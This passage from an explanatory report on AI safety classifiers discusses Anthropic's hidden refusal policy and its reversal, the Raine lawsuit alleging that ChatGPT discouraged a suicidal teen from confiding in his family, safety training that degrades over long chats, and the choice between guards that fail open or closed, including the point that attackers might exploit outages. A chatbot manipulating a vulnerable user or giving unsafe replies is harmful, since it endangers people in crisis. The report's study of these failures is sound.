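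Researchers objected within hours of the release on June 9, 2026. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about researchers who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its own best model for AI research, so he thought the policy would not slow AI progress and would increase the imbalance of power.

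The next day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which is consistent with its original reasoning.

The reversal addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, since outsiders still faced a restriction that Anthropic did not apply to itself. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether, which it did not do. Anthropic also defended the restriction on national security grounds, saying it stopped foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

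### Flags that led to no intervention

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected the danger but that the company did not intervene. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes these figures from their complaint.

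| Alleged in the complaint | Messages |
|---|---|
| Flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Scored above 50% | 181 |
| Scored above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged per week in December 2024 | 2–3 |
| Flagged per week by April 2025 | Over 20 |

The parents say that OpenAI never ended any of these conversations. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that the company's systems "tracked but never stopped". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argue that OpenAI could have stopped the chats or sent them for human review, since it used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports an allegation that OpenAI had loosened its rules so that ChatGPT would continue conversations about suicide instead of refusing.

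In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both sides' figures could be correct, because Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

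On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged more general failures without naming the case. It said that its systems had sometimes failed to block content, usually because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it’s seeing", and that it was adjusting the thresholds. It also said that ChatGPT's safety training could become less reliable in long conversations, so the model might correctly suggest a helpline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

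The complaint alleges that a photograph Adam sent on the day he died, showing preparations for suicide, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Underestimated severity could explain that score, but not why 23 messages that scored above 90% led to no stronger intervention. If the figures are right, the guard detected many of the warning signs, and the larger failure was in how the system responded.

Blocking those 23 messages individually might not have been the right response either. A high self-harm score can mean that someone is describing their distress and needs a careful reply. Flags also rose from two or three a week to more than 20, and a threshold on the weekly count could have triggered human review well before April. But such a rule would expose the private messages of people who write about grief or their own recovery. OpenAI's August 2025 post described human review for threats to other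 people but not for self-harm. The company was considering letting users choose a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could alert in severe cases, which would involve someone the user knows rather than a stranger at a company.

The allegations remain unproven. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the case in a petition to coordinate lawsuits over ChatGPT. A judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

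### Whether to end a chat with someone in distress

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines want OpenAI to end conversations automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm. Ending the conversation would stop the chatbot from giving dangerous information or encouragement later in the chat, even if the model's safety training had weakened over many turns.

Ending the chat could do harm too. Someone who has just told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, perhaps before telling anyone else, may take a sudden ending as a rejection. It also prevents the chatbot from suggesting a helpline or encouraging the person to contact a friend. Some people would start again elsewhere, possibly with a chatbot that has weaker safeguards, or learn to hide what they mean. False positives carry these risks too, and they can outnumber correct flags because so few messages show signs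 of suicidal intent. Many of the people wrongly flagged might be bereaved, worried about a friend or writing fiction.

The argument against ending chats is weaker when the chatbot is making the danger worse. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from letting his family see how he felt. If it did, keeping the conversation open also kept him exposed to a harmful influence.

An operator can keep the chat open without letting it continue unchanged. The system can withhold a dangerous reply and keep responding supportively, with a helpline on screen and a route to a trained person. Each new reply needs a separate check, because the chat model itself may have failed. If replies keep failing that check, the system could replace them with a fixed supportive message and an offer to connect the user to a person. The case for this approach rests more on reasoning than on measurement,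 because OpenAI's post gives no figures on how often ending or continuing a chat causes harm.

### When the guard is unavailable

A guard can also fail to produce a score, for example because its server is down or a developer misconfigured it. A system "fails closed" if it then blocks messages and "fails open" if it lets them through.

Drupal's moderation add-on fails closed. If an administrator hasn't chosen a moderation model and the site has no default, or if the chosen provider doesn't offer moderation, the add-on stops the request with an explanation. This exposes the fault at once. If the add-on failed open, a site could run without moderation for months before anybody noticed. The documentation describes this behaviour for configuration faults but doesn't specify what happens if a correctly configured service stops responding, so an administrator should test that separately.

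To compare the effects of a temporary outage, suppose a guard normally blocks 0.1% of harmless messages, misses 10% of harmful ones, and is unavailable 0.1% of the time.

| Policy during an outage | Harmless messages blocked overall | Harmful messages missed overall |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | 0.2% | 9.99% |
| Fail open | 0.1% | 10.09% |

Failing closed doubles the false blocks, while failing open barely changes the share of missed harm. For a general chat service that mainly blocks insults, failing open would be reasonable. But the table's figures depend on harmful requests arriving at the same rate during an outage as at other times. Someone seeking help with a weapon might wait for an outage or try to cause one, so a guard against catastrophic misuse should fail closed. A system can also switch to a backup guard or a less capable chat model, which reduces the downside of either policy.

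Who has access also affects how much missed harm an operator can accept. *Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record for the British government's GOV.UK Chat, says its developers added a guard because adversarial testing exposed problems that they didn't think better instructions to the chat model would solve. They used a single GPT-4o call to check each answer against several rules, because separate calls would have been slower and more expensive. When an answer failed, users would see the same general message whichever rule it had broken.

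The developers planned to pay particular attention to false positives once people were using the service, because these would restrict what it could do. Harmful content that the guard missed would also make the service worse for users, but the developers considered this acceptable in a closed pilot with limited access. That reasoning would not apply to a public launch, when many more people could see a harmful answer and some would try to provoke one.
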